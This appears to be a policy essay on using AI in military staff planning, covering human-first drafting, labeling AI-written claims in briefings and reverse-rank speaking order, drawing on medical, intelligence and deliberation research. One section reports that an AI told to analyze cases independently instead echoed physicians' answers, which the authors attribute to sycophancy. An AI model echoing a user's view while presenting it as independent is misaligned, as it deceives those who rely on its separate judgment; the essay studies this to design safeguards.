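*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of the two sequences using a language model. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

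The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Twenty-seven physicians could use it from the start. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare its reasoning with the physician's.

| Who answered | Average score |
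|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI-second group scored 75 percent on its own first answers. Both groups did significantly better than that with the AI. The three-point difference between them was not significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favor of AI second to 7.6 points in favor of AI first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it cannot show that the order makes no difference. The AI alone did not score significantly better than the physicians who used it.

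One result counts against the human-first order. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. The interval was wide, from 1.1 to 16 points, but these decisions are the part of the trial most like choosing a plan.

These physicians were also much more willing to change their answers than the radiologists. After the AI-second group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Answering first added an average of 57 seconds to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

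Two faults put the AI-second group at a disadvantage. The AI failed to display the required comparison in about 10 percent of that group's cases. The other fault matters more to anyone designing a human-first order, because it means the trial did not test one in which the person and the AI worked independently.

### Keeping the drafts away from the AI

The AI had instructions to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers. The person running the sessions noticed that its "independent" analyses seemed to follow those answers anyway. Everett and colleagues then counted how often, in 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of a physician's first diagnoses. For the AI-first group, where the AI had no physician's answers to copy, they compared its lists with the diagnoses that physicians in the other group had given for the same cases.

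All three diagnoses appeared in 14 of the 29 AI-second cases (48 percent) and one of the 29 AI-first cases (3 percent). For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent. The researchers thought of this analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample was small, but the difference in diagnoses is very unlikely to be chance. Everett and colleagues link the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may arise because developers train the models on ratings from people who like agreement.

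This kind of copying undermines the comparison that the human-first order is meant to provide. Suppose an officer picks the better of two plans 70 percent of the time and an AI does so 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 62 percent of decisions, and when they agree they are right 90 percent of the time. Now suppose the AI sees the officer's choice, copies it half the time and otherwise chooses independently. They agree on 81 percent of decisions, but when they agree they are right only 78 percent of the time. The commander hears agreement more often, but that agreement is less reliable than the AI's independent answer alone.

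The officer who wrote the draft may be misled too. Nearly all the physicians in the trial said seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. The added confidence is reasonable when the AI reached the same diagnosis independently, but not when it was repeating theirs.

So staff and the AI each have to work without seeing the other's drafts, and telling the AI to ignore the staff's drafts is not enough. It is safer to give the AI no way to read them. Staff can start a fresh session that contains only the source documents, and keep their drafts in a folder the AI cannot search. That will be harder with tools such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, which scan a headquarters' systems continuously. If a planner has asked an AI to tidy the wording of a draft, that session can't provide an independent second opinion.

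The wording of a question can also reveal the staff's draft to the AI. Staff who ask "Is it better to cross upstream?" reveal the option they have in mind, which they can avoid by asking instead, "Propose three ways to take the bridge." Some overlap between the staff's options and the AI's is unavoidable because both work from the commander's guidance. If that guidance calls for a night attack, their agreement on attacking at night is not evidence that night is the right time.

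### If the AI is better than the staff

If the AI is a much better planner than the officers, each officer who sticks with a first draft makes the decision worse, and a rule that encourages first drafts may do harm.

A simple formula gives the size of the cost. Let *h* be how often a person picks the right one of two plans alone, and *a* how often the AI does. Suppose that the person switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of their disagreements, without any sense of which of them is right. The person's final accuracy is then

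*h* + *s*(*a* − *h*)

An officer who is right 70 percent of the time and switches to the AI's answer in one disagreement out of five ends up at 72 percent if the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the officer ends up at 75 percent, 20 points worse than simply following the AI. Real people may do a little better than this formula predicts. It gives about 64 percent for the radiologists in Chen and colleagues' first round, who scored 66, so they had some idea of when to switch.

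The objection is also getting stronger. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial used a GPT-4 system in the winter of 2024–25, and current models are far more capable. The Air Force trial at Nellis didn't measure how much better AI is than officers at choosing a plan, but it would be unwise to design a procedure that assumes the gap is small.

Much of the drawback, however, comes from letting the person who wrote the draft also make the decision. Chen and colleagues combined the eight radiologists' final answers by majority vote. In the round where the radiologists committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, the majority was right on 73 percent of scans and the AI on 69 percent. In the round where they saw the AI's answer first, the majority was right on 75 percent and the AI on 76 percent. We would expect this pattern if committing first kept the radiologists' mistakes different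 from one another's. But the majority's lead in the first case was only three scans out of 75, and the two rounds used different scans and gave the radiologists different feedback.

This suggests that a headquarters should collect the first drafts but not give the officers who wrote them a veto. The commander can rely heavily on the AI and still treat separate objections from five officers as a warning. An officer's draft can also mention something the AI had no way to know, such as the mud on the river bank. The objection to first drafts is a good reason not to let officers defend theirs to the end, but a weaker reason not to ask for them.

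If the AI's record became good enough that officers' drafts almost never improved a decision, the staff could write them less often. They might draft first on one problem in five, chosen at random, to check whether the AI was starting to fail and to stay in practice. No one knows how often they would need to do this.

### A brigade that kept the AI out and a college that wants it in

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division came close to having people draft options before using AI during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the exercise for the Modern War Institute. The brigade's plans officer, commander and operations officer built the courses of action by hand at a map. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the plans officer talked through an operation for 20 minutes while software transcribed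 him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order.

The brigade produced three orders this way in about 23 hours each, within its third of the available time. The captains believe that most brigade staffs are slower, and that the AI left more time for thinking by reducing clerical work. If they are right, a staff could make time to draft its own options by giving clerical work to the AI.

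The brigade was stricter than a human-first order requires in that it never asked the AI for courses of action, so the staff could not find out whether the AI would have produced a better one. It was looser in other respects. An AI tool had already pulled the tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and another had drafted parts of the mission analysis, so the staff's plans rested partly on material that AI had selected. The commander was also at the map from the beginning, so the staff did not develop their plans independently of the commander.

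The captains are describing their own work, with no other brigade for comparison. They report catching wrong unit names, inverted phase lines, invented control measures and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes, but the number of errors they missed is unknown.

Chapa and Cantu worry instead that staffs will ignore the AI, as the Marine Corps students often did. They recommend templates that require AI output at set checkpoints, including initial mission analysis, course of action comparison and risk assessment. They also want planners to compare their own analysis with the AI's in every phase.

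The two positions are closer than they look, because planners need their own analysis before they can compare it with the AI's. A checkpoint could require both the analysis and the comparison, with the AI's output locked until the planner files a sketch. The positions differ mainly on whether the staff should see AI courses of action at all. On that question, the medical evidence leans toward Chapa and Cantu, since the physicians did better with the AI, in either order, than without it. The brigade's executive officer found a middle way by having an AI tool produce hard questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Such questions can expose a weakness without offering the staff another plan to adopt.

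Mission analysis also looks like a good place for the rule, since the brigade and the Marine Corps students both used AI there. If officers read an AI summary of the division's order before the order itself, the summary may anchor them before they draft any options.

An experiment with online shoppers suggests that an AI summary has more influence when people read it before the material it summarizes. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Everyone read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product after each stage. The AI summary moved ratings about half a point more on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews than when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

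People were also poor judges of this influence. The summary moved them more than the reviews did in about 27 or 28 percent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16 percent. These results may not carry over to military planning, because reviews of a dog leash are very different from a division order and the experimenters had made the summaries strongly positive or negative. The cautious lesson is that officers should read at least the key passages of the original order before the AI's summary of it, and that asking them whether the summary influenced them won't reliably show whether it did. It is mildly encouraging that the reviews could still change people's minds after they had read the summary.

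### Throwaway options

A staff can draft its options before seeing the AI's and still gain nothing, usually because it writes a throwaway option, a plan that exists only so that the staff can say it considered another one. A planner who expects the AI's plan to be chosen might spend five minutes on a frontal attack that no competent commander would choose, file it and unlock the AI's output. The log then contains a human option, an AI option and a comparison, although nobody formed an independent judgment.

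It is worse for a planner to privately ask a chatbot for a plan and file it under his own name than to submit a throwaway attack on the bridge, which at least looks like a bad plan. The retyped AI plan looks like a thoughtful human draft, and if it matches the official AI recommendation, the commander will take the match for agreement between two separate sources.

AI makes it much easier to produce throwaway options that look respectable. As a planner at US Forces Japan, Denzel (2026) used language models in live planning with his colleagues. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, he warns that the models produce balanced, defensible plans so easily that a staff can put one forward without having made the hard choices about priorities and risk.

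Denzel also found a good use for quickly generated options. The planners had the models generate several descriptions of the command's purpose, and each one broke down in a different place, usually by putting one of the command's roles below another. These failures helped the planners see that no single description would work, and they recommended that the commander accept three separate roles. Denzel concludes that staffs should show a commander each option and where it fails. His is one planner's account, and he did not test having people draft before seeing the AI's options, but the idea works as a check on throwaway options. A chief of staff can ask whoever wrote each draft when they would actually recommend it. An answer such as "if the enemy pulls the tanks back from the bridge" is a sign of a real option. If the writer can't name any such condition, the draft was probably filler.

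Officers will have reasons to file a draft whether or not they have thought it through. In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the psychologist Michael Bernstein discussed research which found that jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed a disease after reading the images once, with the AI's output already available, than one who read them first without the AI and then again with it. Bernstein said that reading twice takes longer but lowers the legal risk. An officer who expects an inquiry after a failed attack could reason the same way, and a hasty draft timestamped before he saw the AI's options might protect him nearly as well as a careful one.

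Asking each team for only one sketched course of action may help, because a tired team can make an honest attempt at one but may fill out a compulsory three with two bad ones. The commander could also pick one of the human sketches at random for the wargame, whatever the AI recommended. Its author would then have to play it out in front of colleagues, which gives people a fairly strong reason not to submit an obviously bad plan.

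## Labeling what the AI wrote in a briefing

People can compare the staff's options with the AI's only if they can tell them apart. In an extreme case, a planner files a chatbot's plan as his own. More often, AI text enters a briefing in pieces, such as a fuel estimate on one slide and a reworded paragraph on another. By the time the commander sees the briefing, nobody remembers which pieces came from the AI. A provenance label shows which parts of a document came from an AI, which system made them and who checked them.

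### What a useful label contains

A line such as "AI was used in preparing this document" is nearly useless, since it could refer to a corrected comma or to the whole plan. A better label belongs to one particular claim. It names the system and the material it worked from, and it records what a person changed, who checked the result and how sure that person is. The fictional brigade might put this one on a line about the upstream crossing:

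> Fuel trucks will likely be able to use the ford on Thursday night.
>
> *AI draft, planning assistant v4, from river gauge reports to Tuesday 0600; prompt and output at item 14. Capt. Ruiz (logistics) changed "Friday" to "Thursday" and checked the depth against the gauges. Nobody has checked the riverbed. Her confidence is low for that reason.*

The label is more than three times as long as the claim, so a briefing would have room for it only on claims the decision depends on. Other claims would get a short mark, with the details in a file.

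A label like this helps the commander decide how much weight to give the claim. It also helps an officer who disagrees see what to object to, which probably matters more for protecting dissent. Without the label, the engineer who distrusts the mud on the riverbank would be contradicting what looks like the logistics section's settled view. The label shows her that the estimate rests on depth readings and that nobody has looked at the bottom, so she only has to fill a gap that Ruiz has already admitted. She can also see that an AI produced the estimate, so she might check the inputs or have someone rerun it with a softer riverbed. If Ruiz had worked it out herself, the engineer would ask her about it instead.

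### What the intelligence agencies require

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, because their readers usually can't see the informant or satellite that a sentence relies on. Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, address this problem.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. "Likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, and analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The sample label follows this rule by separating Ruiz's judgment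 that the ford will probably be usable from her low confidence in the evidence.

Confidence levels have been hard to standardize. National Intelligence University found that the 2007 version of the directive never defined them, so analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. A label that gives only "moderate confidence" would have the same problem, and the reason for the rating is more useful than the rating itself.

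ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source, and says they should cite the most original usable version. By that standard, a planner who takes a fact from an AI summary of a patrol report should cite the patrol report. The directive also encourages a short statement on the sources as a whole, including which of them meaningfully corroborate one another. Such a statement would help readers spot slides that agree only because they share an AI source.

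When a crisis or a unit-level military operation leaves no time for full sourcing, Directive 206 lets the agency send the product out first and reissue it with sources within 30 days. Sources added later are fine for an archive, but they come too late to help a brigade decide whether to attack a bridge. A staff in a hurry would do better to label a few claims before the decision than to label many afterwards.

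ODNI has since extended these rules to AI. According to Federal News Network, a standard signed in December 2024 covers how intelligence officers cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the following month, requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. The next lines give staff the ability to challenge and reject AI findings, which they can do only if they know which findings came from AI.

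### What the armed forces require

The defense rules are less detailed. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) told users to label documents made wholly or partly with generative AI. The *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes users responsible for labeling such documents but lets them decide whether to add a citation. A Marine staff could therefore comply by putting one line on the cover slide.

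The most detailed of these rules, the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only public affairs. It requires a notice that gives the purpose or extent of the AI's use and confirms that staff reviewed the material. The same facts must go into the file's metadata, and public affairs staff must be able to identify the AI-made elements if asked. These requirements cover most of what the sample label needs, but the instruction expressly excludes other defense activities, so it would not apply to the plan to seize the bridge.

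The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) directs the owners of AI systems to identify and keep prompts and outputs as official records. If they do, a label can point to the record, as "item 14" does in the example.

Maj. Jeremy DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, goes further in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* (2024), recommending a prominent disclosure, a citation for each piece of generated text and a certificate that a human has verified all of it. The certificate borrows from courts that make lawyers certify their filings after some filings cited cases that an AI had invented. It works well for facts but less well for recommendations, because an officer can verify the depth of a river but can't verify that crossing it is the best plan. The certificate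 also refers only to "a human", to allow for documents that one officer drafts and another signs, so an engineer with a question about the crossing can't learn from it whom to ask.

DeLaCerda would not require a citation when the AI only prompts the writer to make an independent decision. That exemption may be too generous for planning, because a chatbot that suggests the upstream crossing has supplied the anchor even if the planner writes every word of the plan himself.

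### Do labels change what people believe?

Labeling a claim "AI-generated" could give it the authority of a machine, or it could make people dismiss sound work. The experiments give some support to both worries, but the effects are mostly small.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), the largest direct test, found that labels had almost no effect on persuasion. In the study, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some got no label. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label and by about one point compared with the human label. Neither difference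 was statistically significant. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6 percent of those told that an AI wrote the message believed it.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a label will make a commander more careful, but the experiment did not test whether labels help people catch mistakes. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers who ignored the label were no worse informed. The researchers had also chosen issues on which few people have firm opinions, and the label included nothing readers could check, such as the data behind the argument.

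Other experiments have found that AI labels lower people's opinion of a text or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of this research, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, learning that an AI had written some advice made people rate the source as less competent, but it didn't change their rating of the advice or their willingness to use it.

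Susanne Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, physicians from internal and emergency medicine were 5.66 percent more accurate when the advice carried the AI label (p = 0.042). Radiologists were 3.41 percent more accurate with the AI label, but that difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated the quality of the advice about the same under either label.

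The AI label may have made the non-specialists somewhat more willing to accept advice without improving their opinion of it. That helps when the advice is good, but Gaube's group did not establish how to keep non-specialists from relying on an AI that is wrong. The Marine Corps students used AI most when working outside their own fields, so planners who see an AI label may often be non-specialists in the subject too.

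In the same experiment, physicians did better when the advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing its basis. In Pesapane and colleagues' mammography study, heatmaps were also associated with a large drop in mistakes. If a slide has little space, it is probably better to use it for the evidence and the checks than for the word "AI".

Labels that show which AI-drafted claims staff have checked could help an officer find more errors. Suppose a briefing contains 100 AI-drafted claims and ten are wrong. Staff checked 70 claims and missed one error, and the other nine errors are among the 30 unchecked claims. An officer has time to examine 20 claims and recognizes any error she examines. If every claim has the same AI mark, she picks at random and finds two errors on average. If the labels show which claims are unchecked, she picks from those and finds six on average.

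### What disclosure costs the officer

The clearest penalty is for the person who used the AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI. This held for several kinds of work and for both supervisors and subordinates. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not prevent the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to people seeing AI use as less legitimate than doing the work oneself. Trust fell less among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell.

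These results don't contradict those of Gallegos and colleagues, because trusting an author is different from accepting a claim. Together, the findings suggest that a commander might accept the AI's fuel estimate as readily with the label as without it, but think a little less of the captain who disclosed its source. The label would then give the captain a reason to hide her use of AI without making anyone more careful.

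Hiding AI use is risky because, as Schilke and Reimann found, people lose more trust when someone else exposes them than when they disclose it themselves. Suppose an officer would lose twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure. Hiding it would then lose less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Judging by how well other people spot AI writing, colleagues are unlikely to raise that chance much just by reading the text.

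### AI teammates that nobody announced

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested that ability in live conversation. They put 905 people into ten-minute, three-person text chats without telling them that one or two members of many groups were AI agents. They instructed some agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian, questioning assumptions and resisting consensus.

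Participants identified 30.8 percent of the AI teammates as AI. They also mistook 27.6 percent of the human teammates for AI, so they did little better than guessing.

People in groups of two humans and one contrarian AI agent reported less psychological safety than people in all-human groups. Psychological safety is the shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. Raters who didn't know which groups included an AI also scored the discussions with a contrarian agent lower. A supportive agent instead improved the discussion and had no clear effect on psychological safety. These results held after the researchers accounted for how well each person could spot an AI.

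But on the one task with an expert answer, ranking items for survival in the cold, people who had talked with a single contrarian agent improved more than people in all-human groups. An unpleasant objector may still be useful, but people paired with two supportive agents also improved more than the all-human groups, so disagreement may not have been the cause.

No group in the experiment knew that it had an AI member, so the results can't show whether a label would have changed anything, but they do show that an AI can affect how safe people feel without anyone noticing it. This could become a problem as AI agents start posting in planning chats. If an agent has instructions to criticize every plan, its label should mention them. Otherwise a lieutenant may mistake the criticism for a colleague's and decide that this staff is harsh on people who speak up. Some systems deliberately present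 a human objection as the AI's own to protect the person who made it.

### When everything has a label

Readers soon learn nothing from an AI label that appears on nearly every document, and the Pentagon is moving toward using AI that widely. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that the memo launching GenAI.mil recommended it for tasks such as writing documents. In a passage that Joint Base San Antonio quotes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that AI should be in everyone's battle rhythm "every single day". Army doctrine writers also use AI, as Stenson (2026) describes in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, so even the manual an officer consults to check an AI's answer may be partly AI-written.

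If 95 of 100 slides carry an AI mark, the mark can't help anyone choose which slide to question, and staff will probably stop noticing it, as people do with any constant warning. One response is to require a mark only when AI contributed more substantially. The Department of the Interior (2026), a civilian agency, asks for a citation when AI has generated or significantly influenced official content. Under that rule, a comma corrected by AI needs no citation, but each officer has to decide what counts as significant, and an officer who expects a penalty will tend to count very little.

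Another response is to mark the claims based on what a person saw or measured, since readers will most need to identify these once AI drafting is normal. The engineer's line might then read "measured at the bank, Wednesday 0700". DeLaCerda rejected certifying that a document contains no AI text, arguing that writers don't certify that their work is free of plagiarism either. But he allowed that a statement on every document would make more sense if people came to use AI routinely without attribution.

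Officers also benefit from accurately marking human observations, whereas marking AI text mostly counts against them. They could still claim a check they never made, but most would find it harder to lie about a specific act at a specific time, such as measuring the river, than to leave the AI box blank.

Software could attach the AI mark automatically, which would catch text pasted straight from an approved tool but miss anything an officer retyped or got from a chatbot on his own phone. The commander can reduce the motive for hiding AI use by asking every section at every briefing what the AI contributed and what they checked, beginning with her own guidance, so that answering singles nobody out. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that some of the penalty for disclosure would remain even then, and University of Arizona researchers don't know whether it will fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

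## Speaking in reverse order of rank

Drafts and labels record officers' views in writing, but the staff also hold meetings, where a captain has to say what she thinks in front of people who outrank her. Under reverse-rank order, the most junior person speaks first and the most senior speaks last.

### The court-martial rule

Armies have long used this rule in courts-martial, where a panel of service members decides whether an accused soldier is guilty. Article 72 of the U.S. Congress's *An Act for establishing Rules and Articles* (1806) required panel members to vote beginning with "the youngest in commission", meaning the officer who had held a commission for the shortest time, whatever his age. Congress had used the same wording in 1786.

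Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, trace this idea to the Talmud, which has the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, give their opinions first in capital cases. They also describe the US Supreme Court, where the justices traditionally discussed a case from the chief justice downward and then voted from the newest justice upward. That arrangement can't have protected the newest justice's independent judgment very well, since he had already heard all his seniors.

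The 1806 law also made members swear not to disclose how any colleague had voted, unless a court of justice required their testimony. The oath kept the votes from outsiders, but the members still heard one another vote. Under the U.S. Code's *Art. 51. Voting and rulings*, members now vote by secret written ballot. The junior member counts the votes, and the president of the panel checks the count and announces the result.

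When members vote aloud in reverse order of rank, a lieutenant can't copy the colonel's vote because he votes first, but the colonel still hears his. A secret ballot keeps the colonel from learning how the lieutenant voted. Neither method limits what the colonel can say in the discussion beforehand, where he may have argued his view for an hour.

Military courts have worried about senior officers' influence over their subordinates even when panel members vote by ballot. *Don't Tug on Superman's Cape* (Behan, 2003) describes *United States v. Wiesen*, in which a panel's president and the members who worked under the president together made up the two-thirds needed to convict. The appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have granted the defense's challenge to the president. Behan, an Army lawyer, thought the ruling was wrong and stressed that members swear to judge impartially. A planning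 staff is in a harder position than that panel, because all of its officers work for the commander they are advising and they take no such oath.

It is difficult to check afterward whether rank swayed anyone. An opinion by the military judge LeCornu describes a panel that voted orally when it should have used ballots. At a later hearing, the panel's president and an enlisted member both testified that superior rank had not influenced the outcome. They may have been right, but an enlisted member has obvious reasons not to say that an officer pressured him.

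A staff can't simply copy the court-martial ballot, because a commander needs reasons as well as votes. If the engineer thinks the riverbank is too soft for trucks, a ballot marked "no" won't tell the commander why. Speaking in reverse order of rank lets her explain the problem before anyone senior has dismissed it. It doesn't help if she already knows or has guessed what the colonel thinks, which is common in planning. By the time she speaks, the commander has issued guidance, the operations officer has been defending the upstream crossing all week, and the section chiefs may have settled their positions in the corridor.

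### The advantage of speaking first

Someone has to speak first, and that person may have too much influence even when nobody is afraid to disagree. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of people who are all trying to find the right number.

Suppose three officers privately think that the brigade's fuel will last two, four and six days. They consider one another equally good judges, so each time someone speaks, the others move their estimates halfway toward the number they have just heard. The officer who thinks two days speaks first. The second officer moves from four to three, and the third from six to four. The second officer then says "three", although she came in thinking four. The third moves again, to three and a half, and says so. If they keep speaking in this order, they eventually agree on about 3.1 days.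 If they speak in the opposite order, starting with the officer who thinks six days, they agree on about 4.9.

The plain average is four. The group misses it because the second officer's announcement already contains part of the first officer's opinion, so the third officer in effect hears that opinion twice. In general, each speaker's starting view counts twice as much as the next speaker's. With three people, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A staff could avoid the problem in this example by having everyone write down a number beforehand, then reading out and averaging those numbers.

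Hartmann and Rafiee Rad looked for established empirical evidence of this effect and found none, although they cite anecdotes and some suggestive research on company boards. Their model also assumes people are fairly naive, since none of them allows for the second speaker having already heard the first. Real officers might allow for this, though probably not by exactly the right amount.

A concern with reverse-rank order is that, in the model, it gives the most influential position to the least experienced person. In practice, senior officers probably won't treat a lieutenant as an equal. When Hartmann and Rafiee Rad let people differ in reliability, those who consider themselves highly reliable ignore a speaker they consider unreliable. Speaking first still helped less reliable members in many of their simulations, but the advantage shrank when the others knew the first speaker was much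 less reliable than they were.

Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, compared the effects of speaking first and being influential. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 people ranking three options and gave each person a different amount of influence over the others. They counted how often a person's original ranking was at least as close to the group's final ranking as anyone else's.

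In groups of three, this was true of the first speaker in 54 percent of runs and of the most influential member in 63.6 percent. In groups of seven, the figure for the most influential member fell to 32.2 percent, below the first speaker's. Speaking first and being influential also reinforced each other. When the most influential person spoke first in a group of 23 or more, the group always adopted that person's ranking.

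A commander who opens a large briefing with an opinion is in that position. This is only a simulation, but it supports reverse-rank order better than the idea that lieutenants are especially wise. The rule lets someone with little other influence have the advantage of speaking first.

### When juniors should not go first

Ottaviani and Sørensen ask who should speak first when advisers care about their reputations. In their model, each adviser has a private hint about the truth, and everyone knows how reliable each adviser's hints are. Advisers want to look well informed once the truth comes out, so each gives whichever answer seems more likely given her own hint and what the earlier speakers said. An adviser whose hints are right with probability *r* reveals her hint only if the group's current belief lies between 1 − *r* and *r*. Outside that range, she gives the expected answer whatever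 her hint was.

Suppose a captain who is right 70 percent of the time and a colonel who is right 80 percent of the time are advising on whether a ford is passable, and the evidence so far is evenly balanced. If the colonel speaks first and says it is passable, the chance that it is passable rises to 80 percent. Even if the captain's own evidence suggests otherwise, she would still put the chance at 63 percent, so she agrees with him either way and the commander learns nothing from her. If she speaks first, both reveal what they know. The commander can then be 90 percent sure of their answer when they agree, and 63 percent sure of the colonel's when they don't.

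The commander would follow the colonel's answer either way, since his hint outweighs hers. But knowing that they disagree could persuade the commander to send someone to look at the river.

Now suppose earlier reports put the chance that the ford is passable at 75 percent. If the captain speaks first, a contrary hint lowers her estimate only to 56 percent, so she says "passable" whatever her hint. The colonel then reveals his hint and the commander follows it, so the commander is right 80 percent of the time.

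If the colonel speaks first and says the ford is impassable, the chance that it is passable drops to 43 percent. This reopens the question, and the captain's honest answer can now settle it. The commander is then right 84.5 percent of the time. In this case, the colonel should go first because only he is credible enough to challenge what everyone expects. Simultaneous written answers wouldn't help either, because the captain would still write "passable".

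*Information aggregation and the order of speech* reaches a stronger conclusion in a similar two-person model. It finds that senior-first order generally works better than junior-first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works better than any fixed order. The last result may not hold in a real staff meeting, where the people who feel free to speak first tend to be senior.

 

These models leave out the main reason armies adopted the rule, which is that junior officers may be afraid to contradict their superiors. The advisers in the models want to be proved right, but a captain may also want to avoid annoying the colonel who writes her evaluation. The more she fears contradicting him, the stronger the case for letting her speak before he does. The models also assume that advisers can't prove anything, but an engineer with a photograph of a truck stuck in the mud can be believed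 without a reputation for good judgment.

### What cockpits can show

Few experiments have directly compared junior-first and senior-first discussion in a real hierarchy, so most of the evidence is indirect. The best-known evidence comes from aviation, where researchers call the gap in power that makes a junior reluctant to object the "authority gradient". When the gradient is steep, a first officer may notice that the captain is descending too low but only hint at it.

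In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board published a study of major airline accidents involving crew errors. In most of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error, and the captain had usually been flying. That fits the idea that captains correct first officers more readily than the reverse, but doesn't prove it. Captains may also take the controls more often in difficult conditions, and the study did not include comparable flights on which somebody spoke up and no accident followed.

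Airlines responded to this kind of accident with crew resource management, training that teaches crews to use everyone's knowledge. Captains practice asking for input, and first officers practice stating a concern plainly and repeating it if the captain doesn't respond. Evaluations have generally found that crews like the training and view speaking up more favorably afterward. Many have also found better teamwork in simulators. The effect on accidents is much less certain, because accidents are rare and airlines were improving their aircraft and procedures over the same period.

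This supports training both sides of the conversation, but it offers little evidence about speaking order, which is at most a small part of the training. Objecting is also easier in a cockpit than in a headquarters, because a first officer can point to the altimeter and shares the risk of a crash. A planner who doubts that the enemy will withdraw has no such instrument, and other people may bear the risk.

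### Giving the AI a turn

If the AI's recommendation is on the screen before the lieutenant speaks, it has in effect come first. The AI may also be the most trusted source in the room, and in Rafiee Rad and colleagues' simulations, a source that was both first and most trusted dominated. Having the humans speak in reverse order of rank then does little to protect their independent judgment.

The earlier example, in which five officers are each right 70 percent of the time and an AI is right 80 percent of the time, gives a rough idea of how much the AI's place in the speaking order matters. In this version, the officers follow Ottaviani and Sørensen's rule, and the commander makes the best use of whatever they reveal.

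| When the AI's answer appears | Chance of choosing the right plan |
|---|---|
| Before any officer speaks | 80% |
| After all five officers have spoken in turn | 84% |
| After the first two officers have spoken | 86% |
| After all five have committed to honest written judgments | 88% |

Putting the AI's recommendation last helps less than one might expect because the officers also influence one another. In a group of five, once the first two officers agree, the other three go along with them, so the commander hears only two independent opinions. If the AI's recommendation comes third, it can contradict the first two, which gives the remaining officers a reason to say what they think. The drawback is that when the first two disagree, the AI's recommendation decides the outcome and the other three officers add nothing.

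The differences between the middle rows are too small to base a procedure on, given how much the example depends on assumptions. Speaking order is a partial substitute for written judgments. A staff with time to write should record their judgments first, then discuss them in reverse order of rank.

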